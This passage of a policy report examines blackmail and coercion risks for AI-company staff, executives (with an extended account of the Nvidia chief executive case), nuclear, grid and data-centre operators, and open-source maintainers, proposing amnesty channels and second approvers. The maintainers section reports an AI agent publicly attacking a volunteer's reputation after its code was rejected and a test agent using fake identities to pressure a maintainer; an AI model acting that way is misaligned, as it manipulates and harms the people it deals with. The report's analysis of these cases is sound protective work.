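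A company can also pay an immigration lawyer for relatives who want to move, brief employees before family visits, and keep a named contact in the police or security service. It should let the employee decide whether to pursue a move. Some parents won't leave their homes, some governments block departures, and a hurried move could attract the attention it was meant to avoid. In the meantime, a temporary transfer to less sensitive work at full pay may be the only protection available.

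The employee needs to be able to ask someone outside management for this help. A person on a work visa may fear losing the job and the right to stay in the country if they mention a threat. After a report, the company also has to avoid any sudden change that the people making the threat could see, because the employee's relatives would suffer for it.

### Why whistleblower laws are not amnesties

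The reporting channels that AI companies must now maintain may not cover blackmail, though employees could easily assume that they do. SB 53 protects certain employees who work on critical safety risks when they report that they reasonably believe their employer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who made the report informed.

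The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wide range of workers, including contractors and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It bans retaliation and can shield whistleblowers from liability for disclosing information if the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. That shield does not apply if the whistleblower committed a separate crime to obtain the information.

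Both laws concern what the reporter reveals about someone else. Suppose a blackmailer makes an engineer copy an internal safety evaluation. She then tells her company's SB 53 channel that she copied the file and that the company's controls failed to stop her. If the weak controls meet the law's conditions, the company can't punish her for reporting them, but it can still dismiss her for copying the file, and prosecutors can still charge her. If she reports only that someone is threatening her, she may not be covered at all, because the danger comes from a blackmailer, not from the developer's activities.

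A developer should run its amnesty channel separately from its whistleblower channel and explain the difference on the first page of both forms. The whistleblower form should tell employees to see an independent lawyer before describing their own misconduct. The amnesty form should state that nothing in it limits their right to report the company to regulators. Otherwise a company could use the promise of leniency to find out who was about to complain.

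### Who should receive the report

A confidential officer inside the company can act fastest on an employee's report of blackmail, because the officer knows the systems and can require a second approval on an account within minutes. The officer can also tell whether a strange request for data is part of someone's normal work. But the company pays the officer, so an employee may worry that the chief executive will find out. Having the officer report to a committee of independent directors, under a contract that management can't end alone, would reduce that worry. The conversation still wouldn't be legally privileged, so a court could order the officer to testify.

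An outside body could serve several developers, including those too small to run a channel alone, and publish their pooled results. Its advisers would have no influence over the careers of the people who call. It could also notice when the same false recruiter approaches staff at several companies.

Parts of such a body exist. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) describes the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six member companies have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call on the US government to set up a centre where developers and security agencies exchange intelligence. Both arrangements are for information about attacks, and neither should collect personal secrets. Meserole also asks for clearer rules on what companies may share under antitrust law and on when the public could obtain sensitive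 information that companies give to agencies, questions that matter even more when the information concerns an employee's private life.

The main objection to an outside body is that it would gather the secrets of people at several leading developers in one place. A thief could steal them all at once, as happened with the US clearance files. The body also couldn't lock an account, so it would have to call the employer in an emergency. It should keep as little information as possible, and share the pattern of an attack without naming anyone.

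Government has powers that both alternatives lack. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* told defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. It lists help with personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance but does not define that help. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. Investigators could also pursue the blackmailer, and prosecutors could decide what protection to offer the victim.

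The drawback is that employees would have to trust the state with their secrets. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, so a programme built on clearances would exclude many of the foreign staff most exposed to threats against relatives. Those staff may also hesitate to confide in a government that recently considered barring them from frontier models. An employee would find it hard to contest a recommendation made without reasons, and a company would seldom dare to ignore one. Any programme should allow appeals to someone outside the agency that made the recommendation, and bar the government from using a person's report of blackmail to challenge their immigration status.

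A developer can use more than one of these. An engineer who receives a threat could first call an independent lawyer through the outside body. The lawyer could then tell the company's officer which access needs protection, without giving the reason. If the engineer agreed, the lawyer could also report the blackmailer to the police or the FBI.

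## Executives and directors of AI and chip companies

A chief executive can usually dismiss the confidential officer to whom an engineer would report a threat. Chief executives can also override many of the controls that bind their staff, for example by ordering an exception to an export check or releasing a model over the safety team's objections. They choose customers, appoint the head of security and lobby governments over export rules, and influence over these decisions can be worth more to a blackmailer than a stolen file. These are ordinary business decisions, so colleagues could not easily tell that a chief executive had made one under pressure.

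A chief executive also has no superior to confide in. The closest substitute is the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can normally remove them. But directors meet only a few times a year, and they depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company and sometimes for their seats. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace any director he confided in.

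Leaders whose secrets are exposed can lose their companies, and the companies can suffer too. Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% early on the day it announced its chief executive's resignation, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Leaders under threat may therefore persuade themselves that giving in protects their employees and shareholders. Directors have less power than executives, but they also need protection because they see confidential plans and vote on who runs the company.

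### Clearances for companies

The United States already vets some leaders of companies that do classified work. Such a company needs a facility clearance, which is a decision by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency that the company as a whole may handle classified information. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which then lists its key managers. The senior manager in charge, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must each hold a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. The chair of the board normally needs one too.

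The company can formally exclude its other directors and officers through a board resolution stating that a named person will have no access to classified information and cannot affect the company's classified work. A parent company can also stay outside the system and let a subsidiary hold the clearance. The excluded leaders are then not vetted, but they still run the rest of the business.

DCSA handles foreign ownership separately. The company reports its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and DCSA decides which arrangement the board must adopt.

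| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| A minority stake without the right to a board seat | The board resolves to keep the owner away from classified work |
| A minority stake with a board seat | A security control agreement, which adds an outside director |
| Effective control | A special security agreement, with more outside directors and limits on the most sensitive information |
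| Effective control that the owner agrees to give up | A proxy agreement or voting trust, under which US citizens with clearances vote the shares |

The outside directors hold clearances and have no earlier ties to the company or its owner. They and the managers with clearances form a committee that oversees security.

Companies are not allowed to advertise their facility clearances, so there is no full public list of the AI and chip companies that hold them, but contracts give some indication. Since 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have held a Pentagon contract for cloud computing at every classification level, which requires clearances somewhere in each corporate group. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker whose majority owner is an Abu Dhabi state fund, has done defence work under one of the foreign-ownership agreements. Elon Musk has said that he holds a top-secret clearance, which he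 obtained through his rocket company SpaceX, now the owner of xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied models for classified work, but neither appears to have said which of its leaders hold clearances. In The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang should have been on lookout for China 'honeytrap'* (2026), the political scientist Craig Albert said he was "pretty sure" that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had no clearance, but he was guessing.

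The clearance system protects classified information, but most AI chips and model weights are commercial products. A clerk with a clearance at a defence contractor has to report a foreign partner, but an executive without a clearance can approve the sale of thousands of advanced chips without doing so. The ownership rules cover shareholders and lenders, not an executive's personal relationships.

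### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and ran it for 33 years. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had assessed that a Chinese businesswoman close to him, Alice Huang, was gathering information for Beijing. She is not related to him, and had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia equipment. International Business Times UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation Involving Nvidia CEO* (2026) notes that the *Times* report did not establish that he knew of any intelligence work or knowingly gave her confidential information. Beijing denies the allegation, which a Foreign Ministry official called "nothing but smears against China".

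On 8 November Huang told employees in an email that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The email, reproduced in King's *What Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in email as board launches probe*, does not name the woman. According to NDTV Profit's *I Was Unfaithful to My Wife*, *The New York Times* reported that he had acknowledged to the board an intimate relationship with Alice Huang. The board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. It also expressed confidence in him and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets.

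Three days later the board met to consider removing him, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook India's *What Happened Behind Nvidia's Closed Doors Before Jensen Huang Resigned?*. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November. Its stock-market filing gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). That week Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not determined whether Alice Huang was a spy. On 18 November the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, told staff that the reasons for Huang's departure were personal behaviour and "a lack of candor", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Ousted Jensen Huang Over Lies and Abuse, Not the Affair* (2026).

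The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, shortly after turning down his offer to return. Nvidia announced that the vote was unanimous, that the directors were now satisfied with his candour, and that input from senior US officials had made them confident his return posed no national security risk. The investigation would continue. The board had also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks, and Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer.

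In a briefing the next day, US intelligence officials said that China's Ministry of State Security had approached Alice Huang for information and that she had stayed in contact with it during the affair, according to Business Today's *No evidence Alice Huang was directed by Chinese intelligence to spy*. They had no indication that she passed on anything significant. Some officials thought that passing on any information would make her a spy, but others considered the evidence circumstantial because the Chinese state can compel business leaders to keep in touch with its security services.

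Jensen Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed House session on 1 December. He said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks said Jensen Huang had acknowledged leaving his phone and other devices in a room with her, but had no reason to think she had taken anything. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Teter told the committees she had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. On 3 December, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He also denied ever giving her confidential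 information, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The board and several federal agencies were still investigating at that point.

No public account so far reports that anyone blackmailed Huang. The closest is National Herald's *The Jensen Huang file*, which repeats a claim from *US News* that a classified US memo concluded that the ministry had recruited Alice Huang partly to pressure him over chip access. It does not say what the pressure would have been or whether anyone applied it, and the November briefing was more cautious. The case is therefore evidence about an executive's exposure and how a board and a government handled it, but not about how an executive responds to a threat.

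### What earlier disclosure would have changed

About a year earlier, Huang had an opportunity to tell the board. In October 2025 *The New York Times* drew attention to his public meetings with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's leaders asked him about them. Reuters's *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (2026) cites two people who said that he described the dealings as appropriate then and again in October 2026. Reuters saw only the 2026 messages. According to Fakti.bg's *Loss of trust led to Jensen Huang’s removal from Nvidia* (2026), *Wired* reported that he had also denied to the board that he had an inappropriate relationship.

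If he had told the independent directors in 2025, they could have removed him from every decision about Megaspeed, had specialists check his devices and asked the government whether it knew anything about her. They could also have stopped the company from calling the relationship routine. They could have done all of this without deciding whether she was a spy. A blackmailer could still have threatened to tell his family or the public.

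Disclosure in 2025 would still have been late. Reuters verified photographs of the two together from as early as December 2023, though it is unclear when the relationship became intimate. Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company began buying large amounts of equipment containing Nvidia chips in June 2024, according to trade data cited by International Business Times UK. A board should therefore require executives to report a close relationship with anyone at a customer or supplier when the relationship begins, as many conflict-of-interest policies already do.

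Telling the board is riskier for a chief executive than telling an employer is for an engineer. In the earlier model, an amnesty that reduced the employer's reaction to 10 made reporting (38) better than complying (50). That model assumed that reporting didn't make the family or the public more likely to find out. But a chief executive who suddenly takes leave attracts reporters. If telling the board made wider exposure certain, reporting would come to 10 + 40 = 50, the same as complying. Directors can reduce this risk by starting with steps that outsiders won't notice, such as passing one customer's account to another executive.

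An executive could disclose a compromising secret to two independent directors, named in advance, rather than to the full board. The full board may include the chief executive's friends and rivals, and a rival could use the secret in a dispute over who should lead. Before telling the directors, the executive could take advice from a personal lawyer rather than the company's.

Directors can't promise complete secrecy, because they owe duties to shareholders and can't let the company publish statements they know to be false. Shareholders have sued Nvidia and Huang over what they call misleading statements about the relationship and Megaspeed. But directors can often act on a private matter without disclosing it.

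### Warnings from government

A defensive briefing is a warning that officials sometimes give to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. Huang testified that he never received one about Alice Huang, which agrees with the October report. According to that report, officials had briefed President Trump about her roughly a year earlier. In spring 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw a classified memo for senior officials. Someone reportedly told Trump about the relationship before a May trip to Beijing on which Huang joined him. Trump denies this.

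Officials are also not known to have warned Nvidia's board before the press reports. The directors reportedly could not determine on their own whether she had links to Chinese intelligence. The government's known input to the board came in November 2026, when the directors were deciding whether to take Huang back.

Officials may have had a good reason not to warn Jensen Huang. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by suspected Chinese spy* explains that alerting him could have revealed that Alice Huang was under surveillance. Some senior officials also came to doubt that he was unaware of her alleged intelligence work, and warning someone who already knows can damage an investigation. But sources told *The New York Times* that Trump was also wary of disrupting chip sales and trade with China. Executives and directors can't rely on the government to warn them if it weighs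 the warning against its trade policy.

A warning would probably have helped most in 2025, when the executive could still have ended the relationship or told the board on his own terms, though he might have disbelieved it and done nothing. Officials could make a warning harder to ignore by giving it to the executive and one independent director together, unless they suspect that director too. The director would not need to know about the affair, only that the government advised caution with a particular customer.

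Routine briefings would solve part of the secrecy problem, just as routine password changes can hide a company's response to a report. If officials brief 100 executives a year and five of them are targets, an invitation reveals little about whether the person invited is a target. But officials can't hide a specific warning about one person in a general briefing. When they decide not to warn someone, they could at least set a date to reconsider and have someone outside the trade negotiations review the decision.

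### Public admission and the price of candour

Huang's email of 8 November removed most of the leverage that the affair could have given anyone, because his family, his board and the public now knew about it. But private messages, photographs or business secrets could still give someone leverage over an executive who has admitted to an affair. Testifying under oath can create more leverage, because anyone who can prove an answer false can threaten the witness with prosecution. An executive who decides to disclose should therefore tell a lawyer everything first, even if the public statement will be short.

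Other executives could draw opposite lessons from what followed. Jones's explanation suggests that lying to the board was a large part of why Huang lost his job, which would mean that an executive should tell the board early. But an executive who looked only at the dates could conclude that denial is safer, because Huang kept his job for a year while he denied the affair and lost it four days after he admitted it to his staff.

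His return makes the lesson even less clear. Trump told CNBC that he had convinced the board, but Huang denies that the president pressured the directors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang denies Trump’s role in his return as Nvidia CEO*. Trump also said that the directors were easy to convince once the share price started to fall. Nvidia's shares had lost more than 30% between 6 October and mid-November, though investors were also worried about data-centre spending. An executive with less influence over the share price, or without a president's support, can't expect the same treatment.

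OpenAI's board had a similar experience in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After staff and investors protested, it agreed within five days of the dismissal to take him back. The dispute showed how hard it is for a board to discipline a popular chief executive for a lack of candour, though it was not about blackmail.

A board can weaken the incentive to be honest by forgiving a lie too easily. Suppose an executive rates the harm of disclosing a relationship at 10, because the board would move some decisions to someone else, and the harm of being caught in a lie at 100. Disclosure is then the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If a star executive expects to return after a brief absence, and so rates the harm of being caught at only 30, disclosure is better only if the chance is above one in three. Boards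 should put the consequences of disclosing and of lying in writing before they know which executive will be affected. The policy could promise that someone who discloses a lawful relationship will keep the job, and state that a false answer to a direct question from the board will normally lead to dismissal.

### A second approver whom the chief executive can't dismiss

Disclosure and warnings help only if the executive acts on them. Requiring a second person's approval avoids that dependence, but nearly everyone who could check a chief executive works for the chief executive.

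Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a blackmailer could coerce the chief executive and the approver each with probability 0.05. If an honest approver who fears for their job stops only one bad request in ten, the blackmailer succeeds with probability 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.045, barely better than the 0.05 with no approver. If only the independent directors can dismiss the approver, and the approver therefore stops eight in ten, the probability falls to 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.012.

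This makes it important whom Nvidia's new compliance officer reports to. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the officer would report to a committee of directors. A week later it said the officer would report to Huang and the board, according to WXXI News. If Huang can set the officer's pay or end the appointment, the officer will find it harder to refuse him. The new board committee has only independent members, but Nvidia has described the committee's job as oversight and has not said that it must approve particular sales.

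A company could require the second approval for only a few decisions:

- resuming sales to a customer that the company has blocked
- moving model weights to another country or to a new partner
- deploying a model over a written objection from the safety team

The US government says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. No public account suggests that Huang tried to reverse this. Still, a chief executive should need someone else's approval to take a customer off such a list, but not to stop a shipment or delay a model.

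A second approver can't control what a leader says in conversation or while lobbying. Officials reportedly feared that Alice Huang could learn about Nvidia's business and Jensen Huang's views on chip policy, and he could have discussed either without anyone's approval. A board can require a colleague to attend a leader's meetings with governments and important customers, but it can't supervise social occasions such as dinners.

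| Design | What it could have done at Nvidia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to two independent directors | Taken Huang out of decisions about Megaspeed | He had to tell the truth |
| A government warning | Alerted him before the affair became public | Officials had reasons to stay silent |
| A second approver | Checked any exception for a blocked customer | It doesn't cover conversation or lobbying |

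A company that can introduce only one of these measures at first should choose the second approver, because it requires neither a confession from the executive nor help from the government. Disclosure should come next, because directors who know about a relationship can restrict the executive's role in ways that an approval system can't.

### The privacy objection

Executives of private companies have not taken government jobs. The Korea Times' *When a tech billionaire's private life becomes America's problem* (2026) notes that an affair is not evidence of spying, but asks whether Americans would be as forgiving if the billionaire were a senior Pentagon official. They would probably ask about his security clearance and the risk of blackmail.

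The objection is stronger than the comparison with officials suggests. A board that asks about sex lives could use the answers to punish people it dislikes. The American exclusion of gay staff shows that such questions can lead to discrimination. The executive's partner also has a claim to privacy and never agreed to the company's rules. If boards required full disclosure, some good candidates would refuse to serve and others would lie.

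A narrower duty addresses much of this. The board needs to know whether its chief executive has a close relationship with someone at a customer, supplier, competitor or foreign government, and whether anyone is trying to pressure him, but not whether he is faithful. The duty would have covered a relationship with a Megaspeed executive without any questions about his marriage. It would apply to the few people who can approve exports, release weights or deploy models, and the directors would record only the steps they took.

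Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing on 3 December, drew a similar line when he told Huang, "Your moral failings are your own" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was concerned with whether Huang had put national security at risk. The narrow duty would still not cover an affair with someone who has no visible connection to the business, including a foreign agent who hides their connection. To find more of these cases, a board would have to investigate its executives' private lives, and the resulting files would be valuable to a blackmailer.

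## Operators of critical infrastructure and shared software

Reactor operators, grid controllers and data-centre technicians have much less say over policy than a chief executive, but some of them can cause serious damage within minutes, while an executive's decisions usually take weeks to have an effect. A volunteer who maintains a popular program can send altered code to thousands of companies in one release. Their protection varies widely. The US government conducts yearly reviews of staff who work with nuclear weapons, and grid companies check criminal records, but many volunteers have nobody responsible for their security.

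### Nuclear work

The US Department of Energy runs the Human Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear explosives or the most dangerous nuclear materials. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, require a high-level clearance and four reviews every 12 months:

- a supervisor judges the person's behaviour from personal knowledge
- a doctor and a psychologist assess their health
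- a manager considers those results together with random drug and alcohol tests
- a security specialist goes through their personnel file

Some staff also undergo a counter-intelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* says this is no longer a general requirement.

Supervisors look for warning signs such as deceit, recurring money trouble, unusual stress and marked changes in mood. Blackmail isn't on the list, though the last item covers any circumstances that suggest a person is unreliable. Someone being blackmailed may well show several of these signs, so a supervisor could notice the effects without knowing the cause.

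Staff must immediately tell the programme's medical staff about any condition that needs medication or treatment. They must also report worrying behaviour by colleagues and anything else that might affect their own work. They can report these to a supervisor, a programme manager, a doctor or a psychologist. This choice helps someone with a secret, because the psychologist may give evaluation results only to the programme's doctors. A supervisor might therefore learn that someone should stay off duty without learning why.

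A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off these duties at once and bar them from the areas that hold the material, even under escort. Under the regulation, this temporary removal is a precaution and "not, in itself, cause for loss of pay, benefits" or other changes in employment. Managers can then reinstate the person, ask for treatment or some other step first, or begin revoking the certification. Someone who completes an approved programme for alcohol or drug problems can return, subject to unannounced tests for three years.

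People who lose their certification can ask for a hearing, but they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify their return. The judge cannot consider evidence that they have reformed since the decision, and must resolve any doubt against them. The regulation sets no maximum length for a temporary removal.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets separate rules for commercial reactors in *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. These cover everyone who may enter a plant's protected areas unescorted, and anyone who could affect its safety electronically, even from another site. The company checks their identity, past jobs, credit, criminal record and references, and a psychologist or psychiatrist assesses them. Employees learn to recognise worrying behaviour in one another, and must report it. They must promptly report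 their own arrests and other serious legal trouble, and the company must reassess their access the same day.

An employee who reports an arrest may temporarily lose access. If the company restores it, the employee does not normally have to mention the interruption when applying to another plant. The exemption does not list interruptions that follow a colleague's report, so people who report their own legal trouble seem to get better terms. An amnesty channel could copy this distinction. A formal refusal of access has much worse consequences, because plants share records of refusals. Another plant cannot admit the person, even under escort, until it has completed a full new review.

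### Whether temporary removal encourages disclosure

In the earlier decision model, reporting blackmail was better than complying if the employer's reaction did less than 22 units of harm. Suppose a period off duty at full pay does 5 units of harm and permanently losing certification does 60. The expected harm is then 5 + 55 × the chance of losing certification, so reporting is better only if the employee puts that chance below about 31%. Guaranteed pay while off duty therefore makes reporting the better choice only for employees who also expect to get their duties back.

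No published study appears to have tested whether the Human Reliability Program makes people more willing to report threats. The closest evidence is about health. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Sensitive Employment Evaluations* reports that 93% of naval aviation personnel who receive mental health treatment return to flight status. At that rate, the expected harm in the model would be only about 9. Yet according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military pilots in the survey described earlier avoided care at higher rates than civilian pilots.

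As with security clearances, the fear may exceed the risk, though the 93% figure excludes people who never sought treatment. People also hide problems in jobs without formal removal rules. In a Canadian survey of 2,219 workers, cited in *Social stigma is an underestimated contributing factor to unemployment*, a third said they would not tell their manager about a mental health problem, mostly because they feared for their careers.

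The Department of Energy could test the effect by publishing how many people return to duty after being temporarily removed, with separate figures for those who reported themselves. A high rate of return would give staff a reason to come forward. If the rate were low, the department would know that its promise of continued pay was not enough.

A blackmailer who hears that someone has been temporarily taken off duty also can't conclude that they reported the threat. Staff in the programme can be taken off duty for ordinary reasons, such as a new medicine, and must see one of its medical staff after five consecutive days of sick leave.

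### What nuclear sites can teach other employers

Managers who want to add a kind of job to the Human Reliability Program must first consider whether locks, procedures or other controls could make this unnecessary. It makes sense for any employer to consider such controls first, since employees who can't reach sensitive material alone have less need to reveal their private lives. Another nuclear rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies to identify jobs whose holders could steal material or commit sabotage alone, with an uncleared helper, or by directing or coercing someone else. An AI company that listed only the people with direct access to its systems would miss managers who can order those people to use that access.

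Two-person rules are easier to apply at a conventional reactor than in most workplaces because several licensed operators work each shift. US rules let them depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it, but a licensed senior operator must approve. That person is already on shift, so approval is quick.

The main weakness of the nuclear approach is that it creates medical, psychological and financial records as sensitive as clearance files. The reactor rules require companies to screen anyone who handles these files, and an AI agent that reads them should have equally narrow access. For example, it could check whether an annual review is overdue without opening the review.

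Regulators are now loosening some of these requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to end repeat credit checks at commercial reactors, on the grounds that criminal-record updates and behavioural observation reveal problems more effectively. It would also drop the annual supervisory review for employees whose supervisors see them often enough to judge their reliability. Dropping that review would probably do little harm. But repeat credit checks are one of the few ways to discover a new debt that an employee is hiding well, since such a debt may not lead to an arrest or odd behaviour.

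Under the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), the weapons programme's regulation would expire five years after the new rule takes effect, unless the department extends it. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless it drew significant objections.

Some newer reactors can already use a less strict access rule that lets colleagues observe one another in person or remotely by video. Video may be enough to show that an operator is drunk, but it is a poor way to notice possible signs of blackmail, such as an operator becoming frightened of their phone.

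### The electric grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its personnel standard, CIP-004, applies to people with access to the computer systems at control centres and other important sites.

| Requirement | When |
|---|---|
| Confirm identity and check seven years of criminal records | Before access, then at least every seven years |
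| Complete security training | Before access, then at least every 15 months |
| Verify that everyone with access has authorisation | Every quarter |
| Remove site and remote access when someone leaves or is dismissed | Within 24 hours |
| Remove access that someone no longer needs after a transfer | By the end of the next day |

Contractors need the same checks. Less important sites face lighter rules that don't require a record check.

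These checks reveal past offences but give little indication of whether someone could be coerced now. Suppose one operator has a six-year-old conviction for theft that his employer, wife and friends all know about. Another has no record but hides large gambling debts and has a brother living under a government that threatens people's families. The standard draws attention to the first operator, whom nobody could blackmail over the conviction, and raises no concern about the second. A theft conviction may still be relevant to reliability, so the check is worth keeping, but a company shouldn't mistake it for protection against coercion.

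A grid company could add an amnesty channel without changing the standard. It must already be able to cut off a departing employee's access within a day, and it could use the same procedure to suspend someone who reports a threat. It would need to add continued pay, a date for reviewing the suspension, and someone to cover the shift, because employees may stay silent if they know their absence would leave the control room short-staffed. A grid company faces the same limits as an AI developer on self-disclosure before any threat, and would do better to offer a confidential adviser than a questionnaire.

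The hardest problem is getting a second approval at night, when a small control room may have only one operator. An operator who has to find a colleague before disconnecting customers might act too late. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation found that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider collapse.

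Suppose a control room has ten emergencies a year and one coerced operator every 200 years. Requiring a second approval for every emergency action would delay 2,000 genuine responses for each malicious one it could stop. The company should therefore let one operator disconnect as much demand as its emergency plan requires. It can still require a second approval for actions that never need to be taken within minutes, such as disabling the devices that protect transformers from damage or changing the control software.

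The second person could approve a request remotely. Regional reliability coordinators already monitor the grid around the clock, and one of them could check the request on a separate display before approving it. Automatic limits could protect the grid until someone answers. An operator who is forced to switch off a district can usually switch it back on, but a wrecked transformer may take a year or more to replace. Equipment that prevents such damage regardless of the operator's commands protects the public and makes the operator less useful to a blackmailer.

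Grid companies also need to control what their AI agents can read. If an office assistant has access to shift rosters, anyone who questions it could learn when an operator will be alone. The assistant can arrange cover using only a list of open hours, and the shift supervisor can fill in the names.

### Data centres and their contractors

No general US law requires data-centre companies to vet their staff for blackmail exposure, or even to check their criminal records. NERC's standard does not normally apply to them, because a data centre is usually a customer of the grid. Most requirements come from customers. Federal agencies require cloud providers to screen people with access to government systems, the payment-card industry requires checks on staff with access to card data, and many companies follow ISO 27001, a voluntary international standard that includes screening. A data centre that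 trains AI models for a private customer may have no obligation to screen staff beyond what its contract requires.

European rules are broader. An EU regulation of October 2024 requires data-centre and cloud providers to verify, where feasible, the backgrounds of employees whose roles call for it. The duty can extend to direct suppliers. Companies still decide which roles qualify and what to ask, and the regulation has no equivalent of the nuclear programme's paid removal and reinstatement. Britain classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but this did not itself create a duty to vet staff.

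Contractors do much of the cleaning, guarding, cooling and electrical work in data centres. A data-centre company's promise of amnesty means little to an electrician who works for a subcontractor that can dismiss him the next day. The company would have to write the promise into its contracts and pay the subcontractor to keep him on at full wages while he is off the site. Otherwise the workers who are easiest to dismiss would have the most reason to hide a threat.

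Contractors can also weaken a two-person rule when one person lacks the skill to check the other's work. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but some lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft then said it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

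A data centre with one technician on the night shift can get its second approval from a remote security desk. The technician asks to open a particular cabinet, the desk checks the request against a repair order, and the lock opens for ten minutes. Encrypting the drives makes a stolen disk much less useful, provided the technician can't reach the keys. One person must be able to use the emergency power switches alone, because a delay could kill someone who is being electrocuted. Running important services at more than one site can reduce the damage from misuse.

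### Pressure on volunteer maintainers

Many widely used programs depend on one or two volunteers. Some have day jobs, but their employers may have no connection with the software and no reason to protect it. XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools used on most Linux systems, was in this position when an attacker gained control of its releases.

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years when, in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute code. The following year, other accounts with little visible history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to let someone else help run the project. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby and that he had limited capacity, partly for health reasons. Over time he gave Jia Tan the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 Jia Tan published one that contained a backdoor into servers.

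Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced what he had found on 29 March, before the altered code had reached most stable versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Based on the timing and behaviour of the complaining accounts, researchers widely suspect that they belonged to the same operation.

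In the 2026 matplotlib case, the agent targeted Scott Shambaugh, one of several volunteers who maintain the library. After he closed its code contribution in February, the agent looked into his past work and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. A person who anonymously claimed to run the agent later said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. Shambaugh did not give in. He described the incident publicly and warned that the same tactic could work against someone who did have something to hide.

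In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent in a test had used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code. The test shows that an agent can try to create the kind of false consensus that appeared in the XZ case, but it doesn't establish how often agents would do so in ordinary work.

| Case | Kind of pressure | Threat to reveal a secret? | Result |
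|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2022–2024 | Complaints and demands to share control | No | The maintainer shared control |
| matplotlib, 2026 | Public attack on the maintainer's reputation | No | The maintainer kept to his refusal |
| UK test, 2026 | Requests from fake identities | None reported | The maintainer rejected the code |

None of these was a known case of blackmail. Collin had already described his limits openly, so a confession would have given him no further protection. He needed someone trustworthy to share the work. The cases are relevant to blackmail exposure because they show that outsiders, and now AI agents, target maintainers for pressure, and that a tired volunteer may face it alone.

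### What could protect maintainers

Sharing a project among several people may reduce blackmail exposure, but it can also let an attacker in, as in the XZ case, where the attacker became the new co-maintainer. How sharing affects the exposure depends on whether each maintainer can publish alone. Suppose, as before, that a blackmailer could coerce each maintainer with probability 0.05, and that each is out of reach a fifth of the time.

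| Who can publish a release | Chance the blackmailer can force one | Chance a release is possible at a given time |
|---|---|---|
| One maintainer | 0.05 | 80% |
| Either of two | 0.098 | 96% |
| Both of two | 0.0025 | 64% |
| Any two of three | 0.007 | 90% |

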